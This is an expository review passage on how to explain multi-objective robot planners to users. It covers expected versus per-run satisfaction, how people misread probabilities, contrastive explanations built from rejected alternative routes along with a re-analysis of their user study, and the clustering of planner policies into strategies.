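Researchers who work on planning with several objectives distinguish two things that a planner could maximise. Let G stand for the totals from one run, such as its minutes and bumps, let u be a function that gives the user's satisfaction with those totals, and let E mean the average over all possible runs. The planner can then maximise either

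u(E[G]), the satisfaction with the average outcome, or

E[u(G)], the average satisfaction with each run.

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and cares about its average power use and delay. It contrasts this with a patient who will undergo a treatment once, for whom the average result over many patients is of little use. The same system can fall into either category. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns* (Hayes, 2022) gives the example of a power station. If its carbon dioxide limit is annual, clean days can make up for dirty ones and the average matters, but if the limit is daily, every day has to comply.

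Judging a plan by its average results and judging it by the result of each run can lead to opposite choices. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a case in which one policy does 1.5 times as well as another on both objectives, on average, but gives no satisfaction in any single run. Similarly, suppose a robot serves people who need both letters and meals, and it brings either three letters and no meals or three meals and no letters, with equal probability. It averages 1.5 of each, but a robot that always brings one letter and one meal is much more useful despite its lower averages.

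According to the survey, a policy should maximise the average outcome when the same person uses it many times and the results add up, and average satisfaction when each run is for a different person. A delivery robot fits both descriptions, because the manager pays for repairs after a year's worth of bumps, while the person waiting for the glass instrument is affected by only one trip. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) makes the similar point that a short average journey is not enough for a commuter who has to get to work on time.

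With a weighted sum, both methods give the same plan, so the delivery robot's planner can use either. They agree only because a weighted sum treats the eighth bump as exactly as bad as the first. The planner would give the two plans that average 0.8 collisions the same score, whatever the weights. Telling them apart would require a different measure of satisfaction and a record of what has already happened during the run. Mertens and colleagues note that keeping that record means adding the running totals to the state. Counting bumps from zero to eight would multiply the number of states by nine, which makes the policy even harder to inspect.

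Some harm also depends on a single moment. Mertens and colleagues point out that the risk of injury in a car rises steeply with the force of an impact, and that many gentle bumps do not add up to one hard one. Several timescales can matter at once, as when a worker who handles toxic substances may be harmed by a large dose in one day, by the total over a month or by low exposure over years. Mertens and colleagues planned a month of shifts for three imaginary workers and found that protecting them on each timescale led to a different schedule. They argue that planners so far have had no way to optimise for all the timescales together.

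People can confuse how precisely an average has been measured with how widely individual outcomes vary around it. Most of the evidence comes from studies of how people read scientific results, which can be presented either way. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) reports two experiments in which people who saw the precision of the average overestimated a treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for it than people who saw the spread of outcomes. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three more experiments, in which even experts confused the two.

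A planner's figures seem likely to cause the same confusion. The planner can calculate an expected value from its model to any number of decimal places, and a user who reads "10.3 minutes" may think the trip will take about that long, when half the trips take six minutes and the rest take nearly fifteen.

### Attributes without natural units

Minutes and bumps at least mean something to the person reading them, unlike the designer's points for intrusiveness. Sukkerd and colleagues argue that an expected sum of such points has no well-defined meaning and that a robot should not report it to users.

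Route A's 3 points, for example, came from one private area and one semi-private area, but three semi-private areas would have given the same total. The scale also reflects a judgement about how much more intrusive private areas are. If a semi-private area adds 1 point and a private one adds 2, a route through one private office (2 points) counts as less intrusive than a route through three open-plan areas (3 points). If the designer had given private areas 4 points, the order would be reversed. Private areas are rated worse on both scales, but the people in the building may not agree on anything beyond that.

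Sukkerd and colleagues' robot therefore reports how many places of each kind it expects to pass through, which a person can picture. But the planner still uses the points to choose the route, so a person can't tell from these counts how many minutes it would add to the trip to avoid one private office.

A measure can be hard to interpret even when it has a proper unit. Shi and Knox observe that aims such as passenger comfort cannot be measured directly and need measurable stand-ins. In their driving example, the stand-in for avoiding collisions is the car's peak acceleration or jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes. Engineers can measure jerk exactly, in metres per second cubed, but few passengers would know whether 2 was a lot. A controller may also do well on a stand-in without achieving the aim behind it, and a person who sees only that the figure has improved would not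 notice.

### How people read probabilities

Planners also use probabilities, and the best-studied example of presenting probabilities to the public is the weather forecast. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what the forecast in the title means. The correct answer is that it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of the people in New York chose it, but in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time. Some people gave other interpretations, such as that three in ten meteorologists expected rain.

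Gigerenzer and colleagues blame the forecast more than the public for misunderstandings. A probability for a single event does not specify which set of cases the percentage refers to (its reference class), so people supply their own. Their paper describes a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that three to five patients in ten would have one, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. A robot's announcement of a 10% chance of a collision could be misunderstood in the same way, since it could refer to one trip in ten or one obstacle in ten.

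A later survey had worse results. In *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change*, Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig (2020) asked 1,004 people in Germany the question, and 23% answered correctly. Nearly half (47%) thought it would rain in 30% of the area. Of 144 meteorological experts at the national weather service, 77% answered correctly.

Leaving out the probability doesn't solve the problem. Fleischhut and colleagues also asked how often a next-day forecast of a summer thunderstorm, given without a probability, is a false alarm locally. The typical guess was four in ten, but the actual figure is about eight in ten. Expressing the probability in words is not much safer than using numbers. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), readers' estimates of what "likely" meant ranged from below 10% to 100%. Ten of the 19 professional forecasters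 put it at 50% or less, and one thought it meant 8 slopes in 100.

Mylne and Roberts (2024) are more optimistic. Their review of research on forecasts, *People don't understand probabilities*, concluded that people do understand probabilities, and make better decisions with them, if the presentation is appropriate. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because people can use a number sensibly without being able to define it. When Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people at what chance of rain they would take an umbrella, the average was 56% among those who had interpreted the forecast correctly and between 51% and 54% among those who had not.

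The umbrella decision is an easy case, however, because it involves one probability, a familiar event and feedback the next day. A robot's user may get an expected count instead of a probability, along with two other totals, for a trip that will happen once. Research on how people understand risk rarely covers decisions like this. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, a review of earlier reviews, found that most of those reviews came from health and that North American and European studies were over-represented.

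### Judging a plan by its totals

The experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues comes much closer. They gave participants a map of a building, the robot's proposed route, its three totals and a price for each, such as a dollar per second. Participants had to treat these prices as their own priorities and decide whether the route was the best one available. In half of the scenarios it was not, because the robot had planned with different weights.

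The task was easier than real life. The prices put every objective in dollars, even intrusiveness, so participants did not have to compare objectives measured on different scales. They could also use a calculator, and the experimenters excluded anyone who could not work out a plan's total cost reasonably well.

One group of 49 people had only this information. Sukkerd and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the answers and estimated that a typical person in this group would be right about 68% of the time when the route matched the prices, and about 44% of the time when it did not, which is worse than tossing a coin. The group's confidence was about 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4 in both cases.

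A tendency to accept whatever the robot proposed would produce this pattern, since accepting is the right answer only when the route matches the prices. Participants could add up the cost of the robot's route, but they had no totals for other routes to compare it with.

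## Explaining a plan by comparing it with rejected alternatives

In the same experiment, another 50 people also saw one to three routes the robot could have taken instead, with totals for each, and they judged its plan much more accurately. Sukkerd and colleagues took the idea for these comparisons from research on how people explain things to each other. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else.

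### Why this rather than that

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and concludes that everyday explanations are contrastive. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls the event that happened the "fact" and the event that the person expected the "foil".

People often leave the foil unsaid. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" might mean "rather than leave it closed", "rather than open the window" or "rather than let Michael open it", and each version needs a different answer. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. Similarly, "to avoid collisions" doesn't explain why a robot chose the north corridor over the south corridor if both are equally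 clear.

According to Miller, people mostly ask for explanations when something surprises them, and the foil is then whatever they had expected. Knowing the foil also makes the answer shorter. Miller's later *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) cites Lipton's rule that the answer to "why P rather than Q?" must give a causal difference between the two. If a program has labelled a picture of an insect as a beetle, a full explanation would have to cover every feature that counted, including its legs, wings and eyes. To explain why the label was not "spider", it is enough to say that the animal has six legs. Lipton added that the fact and the foil need largely similar histories, because otherwise it is unclear where an explanation should start.

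Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, disagree. They think that people who are merely curious may ask about a plain fact with no foil in mind. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), by Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, mentions that Ruben also doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive, and thinks that older theories could account for them even if they were. The dispute matters little here, because a person who asks about a robot's detour has usually expected a shorter route. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review, also reports that several studies have found that people's questions about plans are contrastive.

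### Labelling the model

A planner needs only one number for the cost of each action in each state. Once an engineer has combined time, collisions and intrusiveness into that number, the model no longer records how much each contributed, so software cannot use it to explain the trade-offs between them.

Sukkerd and colleagues therefore have the engineer keep the parts separate and label them. In the delivery robot's model, each location is labeled with its kind of area, and each move with its distance and the density of obstacles along the way. Each quality attribute has its own formula. The formula for travel time uses distance, the one for collisions uses obstacle density, and the one for intrusiveness uses the kind of area. The engineer also supplies a vocabulary that links each part of the model to ordinary words.

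This takes work for every new kind of system, and the explanations can only mention what the engineer has labelled.

From the labelled model the software can calculate a separate total for each attribute of any policy, using the step-by-step formula for expected totals given earlier. (For a system that runs indefinitely and has no goal to reach, it calculates a long-run average per step instead.) It then puts the totals into ready-made sentences, with a different form for each of three kinds of attribute:

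| Kind of attribute | Example | Wording of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Count of events | Collisions | "the expected number of collisions is 0.8" |
| Standard measurement | Travel time | "the expected travel time is 10 minutes" |
| Non-standard measurement | Intrusiveness | "non-intrusive at 5 locations and somewhat intrusive at 2 locations" |

These sentences are in some tension with Miller's survey, which also found that people get less from probabilities than from causes. "The expected number of collisions is 0.8" states a consequence but leaves out the boxes in the corridor that would cause it. But the planner chose the route because of its totals, so they correctly explain the choice. A user who wants to know why the other route would involve more collisions has to look at the map, which shows the obstacles.

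### Searching for an alternative worth showing

Sukkerd and colleagues compare the robot's plan only with Pareto-optimal policies, because each of these would give up something on one attribute to gain something on another. Most of the huge number of other routes the robot could take are bad, and comparing its plan with one that goes round the building twice would make almost any plan look sensible.

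The software runs one search per attribute. To find a faster alternative, for example, it looks for a policy that cuts the expected travel time by at least a chosen amount. Write π for the robot's plan, π′ for the alternative, Jᵢ for the expected total of attribute i, and δᵢ for the chosen improvement. The alternative must satisfy

Jᵢ(π′) ≤ Jᵢ(π) − δᵢ

If the plan takes 10 minutes and the chosen improvement is one minute, the alternative may take at most 9. Among the policies that meet this limit, the software picks the one with the lowest weighted cost, using the robot's original weights for the attributes other than time. Since the limit already constrains time, the software reduces the weight on time to a small number, but keeps it above zero so that it still picks the faster of two policies that are equally good on everything else.

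The software solves for the expected number of times the robot takes each action in each state. Equations keep these numbers consistent by requiring the robot to leave each location as often as it enters it, except at the start and the goal. Multiplying each number by the minutes its action takes and adding the results gives the expected travel time, which has to stay within the limit. This is a linear program, which standard methods can solve.

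For this problem, the best solution to an ordinary linear program often involves chance. Suppose one route takes 8 minutes, another takes 10, and the limit is 9. A robot that tossed a coin between them at the first junction would average exactly 9 minutes and satisfy the limit. Sukkerd and colleagues rule out such policies because the robot will make the trip only once and because a policy that depends on coin tosses is harder to describe. They add a yes-or-no variable for every action so that the solution can use only one action in each state, which makes the policy deterministic.

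The improvement δ can be too small or too large. If it is tiny, the search may return a route that saves two seconds and adds 0.01 collisions. A user who sees that the robot rejected this route learns almost nothing about how it balances speed and safety. If δ is large, there may be no policy that meets the limit. Sukkerd and colleagues suggest aiming for a fairly large improvement and treating the limit as soft. The alternative may then miss the target, with a penalty that grows with the size of the miss, but it must never be worse than the robot's own plan on the attribute being improved. They leave the choice of target and penalty to designers.

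That choice can determine whether the user reaches the right conclusion. In an invented example, a robot has three Pareto-optimal routes. It treats a collision as equivalent to 20 extra minutes of travel, while its user would treat one as equivalent to only 4.

| Route | Minutes | Expected collisions | Cost with the robot's weights | Cost with the user's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's plan | 10 | 0.4 | **18** | 11.6 |
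| Slightly faster | 9 | 0.9 | 27 | 12.6 |
| Much faster | 5 | 1.0 | 25 | **9** |

With a target improvement of one minute, both other routes qualify, and the search returns the slightly faster one because it has fewer collisions. The user sees that this alternative is worse by their own standards too, and may well conclude that the robot's plan is the best available. With a target of four minutes, the search returns the much faster route, and the user can see that the robot's plan is wrong for them.

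### Gain, loss and judgement

The last step is to fill in a template paragraph. The paragraph describes the improvement that the robot could have made, shows the alternative route on a map, and states how much worse the other attributes would get. It ends with a judgement that the gain is not worth the loss.

*Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021), a set of slides, gives the example of a robot that plans a route expected to take 5 minutes, involve 0.2 collisions, and be somewhat intrusive. According to the explanation, a more direct path would take 4 minutes but would raise the expected collisions to 0.4 and be very intrusive, and the time saved is "not worth" these increases. If no policy can improve on the plan for some attribute, the explanation describes the plan's value for that attribute as already the best possible.

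A rejected alternative also reveals something about the weights, even when the explanation doesn't state them. In another of Garlan's examples, the robot plans to go through Corridor A, which takes 2 minutes and has a 0.05 probability of collision, instead of Corridor B, which takes 1 minute and has a 0.2 probability. The robot accepts an extra minute to lower the probability of collision by 0.15, so if only time and collisions matter, it treats a collision as at least as bad as 6.7 minutes of delay. A user who would wait only three minutes to avoid a collision can tell that the robot's priorities differ from theirs.

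The judgement "not worth it" follows from weights that a designer chose, but the explanation neither mentions this nor gives a user who disagrees any argument for the weights. The template's phrase "I decided not to do that" is also a little misleading, because it suggests that the planner considered this particular route and rejected it. The software actually finds the alternative by solving a second planning problem with an added limit. The figures in the explanation are still accurate if the model is accurate.

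The method also leaves open how to show a policy that doesn't look like a route. Sukkerd and colleagues drew both policies on a map of the building and did not attempt a general way to summarise policies. Garlan suggests using the method to schedule an outpatient clinic, where a hospital must balance waiting times against overtime and idle staff, but it is less obvious how to draw a policy of that kind.

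### The experiment

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All had passed a test on applying a list of prices to a plan. The experimenters randomly assigned each person to see either totals only or totals and alternatives. They later excluded seven people for invalid answers, leaving 49 who saw only totals and 50 who also saw alternatives.

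Both groups judged the robot's routes against a list of dollar prices. Each of the 16 price lists came with three building maps, making 48 different questions. The maps had the same corridor layout, but the obstacles and private areas were in different places. Each person judged three routes, giving 297 answers in total. Half of the routes were the best available at the prices given (aligned plans) and half were not (misaligned plans).

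The statistical model gives these approximate chances of a correct answer for a typical participant:

| | Totals only | Totals and alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned plan | 68% | 89% |
| Misaligned plan | 44% | 75% |

The percentages are not in the paper but follow from its three coefficients. The model starts at 0.75 for someone who judges an aligned plan without seeing alternatives. It adds 1.34 if the person sees alternatives and subtracts 1.01 if the plan is misaligned. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the sum x into a probability. For someone who sees alternatives to a misaligned plan, x is 0.75 + 1.34 − 1.01 = 1.08, which gives 75%. The model assumes that alternatives help by the same factor on both kinds of plan. Sukkerd and colleagues found no significant evidence against this assumption, but because of it, the four percentages are not independent measurements.

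The paper reports its main result as an odds ratio of 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12), but wrongly says that people with explanations were 3.8 times more likely to be correct. Garlan's slides repeat the mistake. If it were true, accuracy on misaligned plans would have risen from 44% to 167%. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. On misaligned plans, the odds rose from about 0.8 to about 2.9, a factor of 3.8, while the chance of being right rose by a factor of only 1.7. On aligned plans, that chance rose by a factor of 1.3. If the figures for the group without alternatives are right, the confidence interval puts the other group's accuracy on misaligned plans between 61% and 85%.

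This is still a large effect. According to the same model, people who saw only the totals accepted 68% of the aligned plans and 56% of the misaligned ones, so their answers depended very little on whether the plan was right. Garlan describes this as a tendency to agree with the robot when there is no explanation. People who saw alternatives accepted more of the aligned plans (89%) and fewer of the misaligned ones (25%), so the alternatives did not simply make them more suspicious.

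Their confidence also rose, from about 2.8 to about 3.2 on the scale from 0 to 4 (a difference of 0.42, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.74). To combine confidence with accuracy, Sukkerd and colleagues scored each answer by its confidence, positive if the answer was right and negative if it was wrong. Seeing alternatives raised this score by 1.72 points. On misaligned plans, it rose from about −0.2 to about 1.5, so people without alternatives scored slightly below the 0 they would have received for reporting no confidence.

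The evidence that the explanations calibrated people's confidence is weak. People were about as confident on misaligned plans as on aligned ones, with or without alternatives, although they made more mistakes on the misaligned ones. A rough calculation from the published coefficients also suggests that the scores are close to what they would have been if people had felt equally sure of their right and wrong answers. The alternatives made people right more often and somewhat more confident, but it is unclear whether they also helped people notice which of their answers were doubtful.

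### Understanding or arithmetic

Sukkerd and colleagues treat a correct judgement of the plan as a sign that the person understands the planner's reasoning. But participants might have judged the plan correctly without knowing how the robot weighed its objectives. They had a price for everything and a calculator. When the robot's plan was misaligned, one of the alternatives on the screen might have been cheaper at those prices, and adding up the two costs would have shown that the plan was not the best.

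The experiment cannot rule this out, because no group saw the alternative routes and their totals without the sentences about gain, loss and judgement, and no group saw the robot's weights as a list of prices to compare with their own. Either group might have done just as well. The paper also does not report how often a displayed alternative was cheaper than the robot's plan. The invented example with three routes shows that an alternative need not always be cheaper, which could account for some of the remaining mistakes.

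Sukkerd and colleagues reasonably reply that judging whether a plan suits one's own priorities is useful in real life, since a robot's weights will sometimes differ from what its user wants. Someone sending a parcel can check whether there is a better route without understanding how the planner works. In a large building they could not find that route by themselves, so the software helps by finding it for them. On this view, the experiment is good evidence that the software helps people make decisions, but much weaker evidence that they understood the planner. Someone who understood the robot's priorities should be able to predict its route in an unfamiliar building, which the experiment did not ask participants to do.

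A more serious limitation is that the experimenters supplied the prices. This let them mark answers as right or wrong, but real users rarely know how many dollars a minute or a visit to a private office is worth to them. A user who reads that the robot could save a minute but would have 0.2 more collisions may have no firm opinion about whether it should do so.

In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that people discover which trade-offs they would accept only when they see concrete plans. For example, someone might ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8 and then gladly take a slightly lower-rated one at less than half the price. The researchers studied AI agents that plan trips and shopping. Each agent had a limited number of exchanges with a user before it had to write down the conditions under which the user would accept a plan.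 Agents that showed the user plans did better than agents that asked about preferences. In travel planning, they scored 9.7 points higher on a 100-point measure of how well these conditions matched the plans the user would accept.

However, the users in these tests were simulated. Zhang and colleagues checked the simulation with 20 people, whose individual choices matched it 76% of the time, but these people were choosing for a traveller described to them rather than for themselves. The results give some reason to expect comparisons to help people who are unsure of their own priorities, though neither experiment tested this directly.

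The size of the problem also matters. With three objectives, there were at most three alternatives, each shown as a line on a small map. A system with ten objectives could produce ten alternatives, each better on one attribute and worse on several others.

### Explaining a robot's route move by move

In the same year, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) at the University of Virginia also drew on Miller and explained the route of a robot planning with an MDP, in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*. They compared single moves, whereas Sukkerd and colleagues compared whole policies.

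Their software first picks out the critical states, where the choice of move makes a big difference, and then explains only the moves made in those states. In their example, a robot on square 10 of a grid can expect to travel about 5.7 more squares if it tries to go east, and about 9.7 if it tries to go south. The gap of 4 is above the threshold the designer set, so square 10 is critical.

The software can then give two kinds of reason for a move. The first, which Chen and colleagues call responsibility, concerns how much the move affects the objective, as in "We move east at grid 10 because it leads to the shortest route." The second, constrictiveness, concerns how many important choices remain open afterwards. Going east leaves four such choices and going south leaves two, so the software can also explain that east gives the most flexible route.

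Chen and colleagues showed 100 people on Mechanical Turk three maps, each with a route and seven types of explanation. The types included no explanation, a plain list of every move, and a full version that covered only the critical moves and gave both kinds of reason. People rated how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it to be correct.

Giving a reason for a move raised ratings of understanding compared with stating the move alone, while leaving out the uncritical moves lowered them. Chen and colleagues predicted that the full version would raise understanding. It did not, although people got through it faster than through the plain list. They nevertheless summarize the result as showing that contrastive explanations increase understanding overall. Given a choice, about 58% of people preferred a plain list of all the moves, and 26% preferred a list of only the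 critical ones.

These results look less favourable than those of Sukkerd and colleagues, but the two experiments measured different things. Chen and colleagues asked people to rate how well they understood, and did not set a task with right and wrong answers. People may rate an explanation highly because it looks complete. Similarly, Chen and colleagues suggest that people trusted the plain list because it appeared to contain more information, although the researchers believed it did not.

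The sentences also differed. "Because it leads to the shortest route" justifies the move without giving figures or stating what was sacrificed, so a user who would have preferred a longer, safer route cannot tell how much safety the robot gave up. The explanation compares the move with every other possible move at once, not with a route the user might want.

### What later studies add

A follow-up study, *Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback* (Boggess, Chen and Feng, 2020), let people choose which part of a route to explain, in how much detail and in what words. People could also ask why the robot made one move rather than another. The answer was that the move was part of the best plan for an objective such as the shortest route, and that a different move could not guarantee this. The 88 participants with valid responses were more satisfied with these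 explanations than with a basic list of moves, but did not report understanding them any better. Perhaps this is because they could learn little more from the answer than that the planner chose the move because it was the best one.

In *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning*, Liu, McAreavey and Liu (2024) came closer to comparing whole plans. Their software schedules a home's washing machine, dishwasher, car charging and battery to keep the electricity bill down. Some of the 128 participants could add a requirement, such as a different time for the washing, and see the resulting schedule next to the recommended one, with the difference in cost. They were significantly more satisfied with the recommended schedules than people who saw only those schedules. They also rated the schedules as easier to understand, but that difference was not significant.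 They spent a median of 55 minutes on the study, mostly waiting for the planner, compared with 15 minutes for the others. Each new comparison requires solving another planning problem, which took about two minutes on average. The method of Sukkerd and colleagues similarly needs one extra search for every attribute.

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) gave people a full explanation, a contrastive explanation or no explanation of actions by a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Both systems choose among plans according to their goals and what they take to be true. Software generated the explanations, and the contrastive ones included only the reasons that bore on the difference between the action and its foil, the alternative it was compared with. In a separate test on 1,000 randomly generated sets of plans, the contrastive explanations stayed roughly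 the same length while the full ones grew longer, so contrastive explanations could save a lot of reading in a complicated system.

Among the 104 people whose answers Winikoff analysed, those who got contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who got full ones. For the pancake robot, the medians were 3.5 and 3.0 out of 5. But neither group trusted the systems significantly more than the people who got no explanation, and in two of the six scenarios, people who got a full explanation were less likely than those who got none to think the system had done the right thing. Winikoff suspects that overly long or complicated explanations can put people off. The systems in the study deserved trust, so the results do not show whether contrastive explanations would also have made people trust a system that was wrong.

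*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) reports the least encouraging result. Participants predicted what a software agent would do in a maze, using a diagram of yes-or-no questions that led to its next move. The complete diagram always gave the move. The contrastive diagram gave it only where the agent differed from Alice, an imaginary player whose simple strategy participants had memorised, and otherwise showed that the agent did the same as Alice. Participants never did significantly better with the contrastive diagram, even when it was much shorter. When both diagrams were large, they answered faster with the complete one, though accuracy did not differ significantly.

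Narayanan and colleagues suggest that it takes effort to keep Alice's strategy in mind. Participants in the experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues didn't have to remember anything, because they could see both the robot's plan and the alternative. They also had to judge a choice between plans, and a comparison naturally helps with that task. Someone who has to predict the next move needs to know the policy itself. The maze result is therefore compatible with the 2020 finding, but it is a good reason not to extend that finding to every kind of understanding.

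None of these later studies asked people to detect a plan made with the wrong priorities. The jump from 44% to 75% therefore still rests on one experiment with 99 people, carried out by the researchers who had designed the method. The later work mostly measured satisfaction, trust and self-rated understanding, and on those the advantage of comparison is modest and depends on the situation. One small point in favour of comparing whole plans comes from *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), by van der Waa and colleagues, in which 82 people preferred explanations of an overall strategy to explanations of a single action. The example was so simple, though, that the right action was usually obvious anyway. (Comparisons of single actions are more common for controllers that learn, which come up later.)

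Winikoff's scenarios also point to a weakness in letting software choose the alternative. In one, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with tossing the pancake. The explanation left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip, because that was a reason for doing either. People preferred the full explanation in this case, and Winikoff thinks many of them had never considered tossing. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) addresses this problem by predicting what the person would have chosen and using that as the alternative.

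Sukkerd and colleagues instead search for routes that are Pareto-optimal and differ enough from the plan, whether or not anyone expected them. A user who always walks past the kitchen may wonder why the robot doesn't. If the kitchen route is slower and more cluttered than the robot's plan, and at least as intrusive, the search will never return it. That user would need a different kind of explanation, one that lets them ask about the kitchen route directly.

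## Showing which trade-offs are possible and which wishes conflict

A user who asks about the kitchen route wants to know what the robot would have to give up to take it. To answer, the software has to consider all the policies the robot could follow, not just one plan and its closest alternatives, and there are far too many to list. Researchers have tried two approaches. One is to group the policies into a few broad strategies and show which weights on the objectives lead to each. The other is to let people list their wishes, such as passing the kitchen or arriving within ten minutes, and tell them which combinations no policy can satisfy.

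### Sorting plans into strategies

Wohlrab and colleagues sort policies with standard statistical tools. They tried this on a delivery robot in a building much larger than the one in their two-route example. The larger building has 69 locations, 30 of them private or semi-private, and 194 connections between locations, 31 of them partly or fully blocked.

The software first runs the planner repeatedly (215 times for the robot) with different weights, spread evenly over the possible combinations. Each resulting policy becomes a table row containing the weights, the expected total for each quality attribute, and the robot's action at every location where it had a choice.

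The next step is to find the columns that matter. Principal component analysis replaces many columns of numbers with a few new axes, each a weighted mixture of the old columns. The first axis points in the direction where the rows differ most, and the second captures as much as possible of the remaining difference. An analyst can then ignore any column that contributes little to either. A choice such as "from location 11, go to location 12" isn't a number, so the software analyzes choices with multiple correspondence analysis, a similar method for categories.

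The software then groups similar policies into clusters. Finally, it learns a decision tree, which uses yes-or-no questions about the weights to predict what the robot will do at a particular location.

For the delivery robot, this produced four groups, which the researchers inspected and named fast, balanced, collision-avoidant and intrusiveness-avoidant. Policies that kept the robot out of private areas took longer and led to more collisions, while those that avoided collisions sent it through many private areas. The weight on intrusiveness accounted for more of the difference between policies than either of the other weights, so it makes sense to consider privacy first when setting the weights for this building. This could differ in another building, because Wohlrab and colleagues placed the private areas and obstacles at random.

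The groups diverge at location 11, which is private. Fast and balanced policies usually avoid it. Intrusiveness-avoidant policies tend to go from 11 to location 13, which is public, and collision-avoidant ones to location 12, which is private. According to the decision tree, weights of 0.3 for intrusiveness, 0.3 for collisions and 0.4 for travel time also send the robot from 11 to 12. So a person who weights the three aims nearly equally gets a robot that drives through two private places in a row, which they might not have expected.

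In the second demonstration, a simulated fleet of drones flies through five segments looking for targets while threats on the ground may shoot it down. The fleet can change altitude, fly in a tight or loose formation, and switch electronic countermeasures on or off. Tight formations and countermeasures make the fleet safer but more likely to miss targets. With only these two objectives, one weight describes a person's priorities because it determines the other.

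Here the software found three groups of policies: risk-takers, destruction-avoidant and extremely destruction-avoidant. The decision tree shows what the fleet does in the second segment when it is at altitude 3, in tight formation, with countermeasures on. If the weight on survival is below 0.82, the fleet descends by two levels. From 0.82 up to 0.91 it stays at the same altitude, and at 0.91 or above it climbs by one level.

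Thresholds like these are probably the method's most useful result. Someone who puts 0.8 on survival and 0.2 on finding targets may well think they have asked for caution, but the fleet will still dive. The thresholds also explain the sizes of the groups, which contain 81.5%, 9.5% and 9% of the policies. Those shares nearly match the widths of the three weight ranges, as they should if the software tries weights at even intervals. A large group therefore means that many weights lead to similar behaviour, not that the fleet has many different ways of taking risks.

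| | Delivery robot | Drone fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Policies computed | 215 | 200 |
| Variance captured by two axes (numbers) | 74.7% | 65.3% |
| Variance captured by two axes (choices) | 77.8% | 56.1% |
| Variables still relevant (numbers) | 20 of 22 | 15 of 16 |
| Variables still relevant (choices) | 25 of 35 | 35 of 80 |
| Strategies | 4 | 3 |

Variance here means the amount by which the policies differ, so a plot with two axes leaves out between about a fifth and over two-fifths of it. In their discussion, Wohlrab and colleagues report a 29–56% reduction in information, but this applies only to the choices. For the numbers, the method removed two variables in one system and one in the other. The grouping also involves some judgement. The drone data supported five groups when the policies were encoded as numbers and three when they were encoded as choices, and the researchers used three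 because the choices described the behaviour more directly.

They evaluated whether the method could be applied and how much it compressed the data, but did not test it with users. They say its main disadvantage is the expertise needed to read the plots. They also went through 24 example systems from their research community, but only to work out what data each would have to supply. The whole analysis of the robot took about a minute on a laptop. They see the method as a way to train people before they set weights, and don't expect anyone to run it continuously while the robot drives.

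A later tool is meant for people who can't read such plots. In *What Impact do my Preferences Have?*, Wohlrab, Vierhauser and Nilsson (2024) first asked seven people to work out a robot's best route from a set of weights using pen and paper. The participants found this slow and difficult. The researchers then built a dashboard with sliders for setting how much one aim matters compared with another. It maps the best route alongside alternatives and their costs, explains in words why the route is best, and marks where the routes diverge. Seven people tried it while thinking aloud, and the results suggest that it helped them understand the effect of their preferences. Four of the seven had also taken part in the interviews that determined the tool's features, so the results are encouraging but preliminary.

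### Compromises that weights cannot reach

Sliders and sampled weights can miss the same Pareto-optimal plans. Suppose a robot has three plans, each described by its minutes of delay and the number of times it disturbs people: (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0). All three are Pareto-optimal, and many people would choose the second.

No weighting ever selects it. If w is the weight on delay and 1 − w the weight on disturbances, the three plans score

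10(1 − w), 6 and 10w

where lower is better. The first and last scores always add up to 10, so one of them is always 5 or less, and the middle plan's 6 loses. Trying a million weights instead of 200 would make no difference. If the middle plan had cost (4, 4), any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would have selected it.

Roijers (2015), in *Efficient Methods for Multi-Objective Decision-Theoretic Planning*, defines a convex coverage set as a set of policies that contains a best one for every possible weighting of the objectives. It is typically much smaller than the full Pareto set and easier to compute. Roijers argues that it is often enough, because a system that may choose at random can mix the policies in it. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two extreme plans averages five minutes and five disturbances, which is better than the middle plan on both measures.

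That average is of little use to someone sending a single parcel, who gets either ten disturbances or ten minutes of delay, not the compromise they wanted. Wohlrab and colleagues use policies that don't randomize, so even their balanced group contains only plans that some weighting selects. If the building also allowed a compromise like (6, 6), their plots would not show it.

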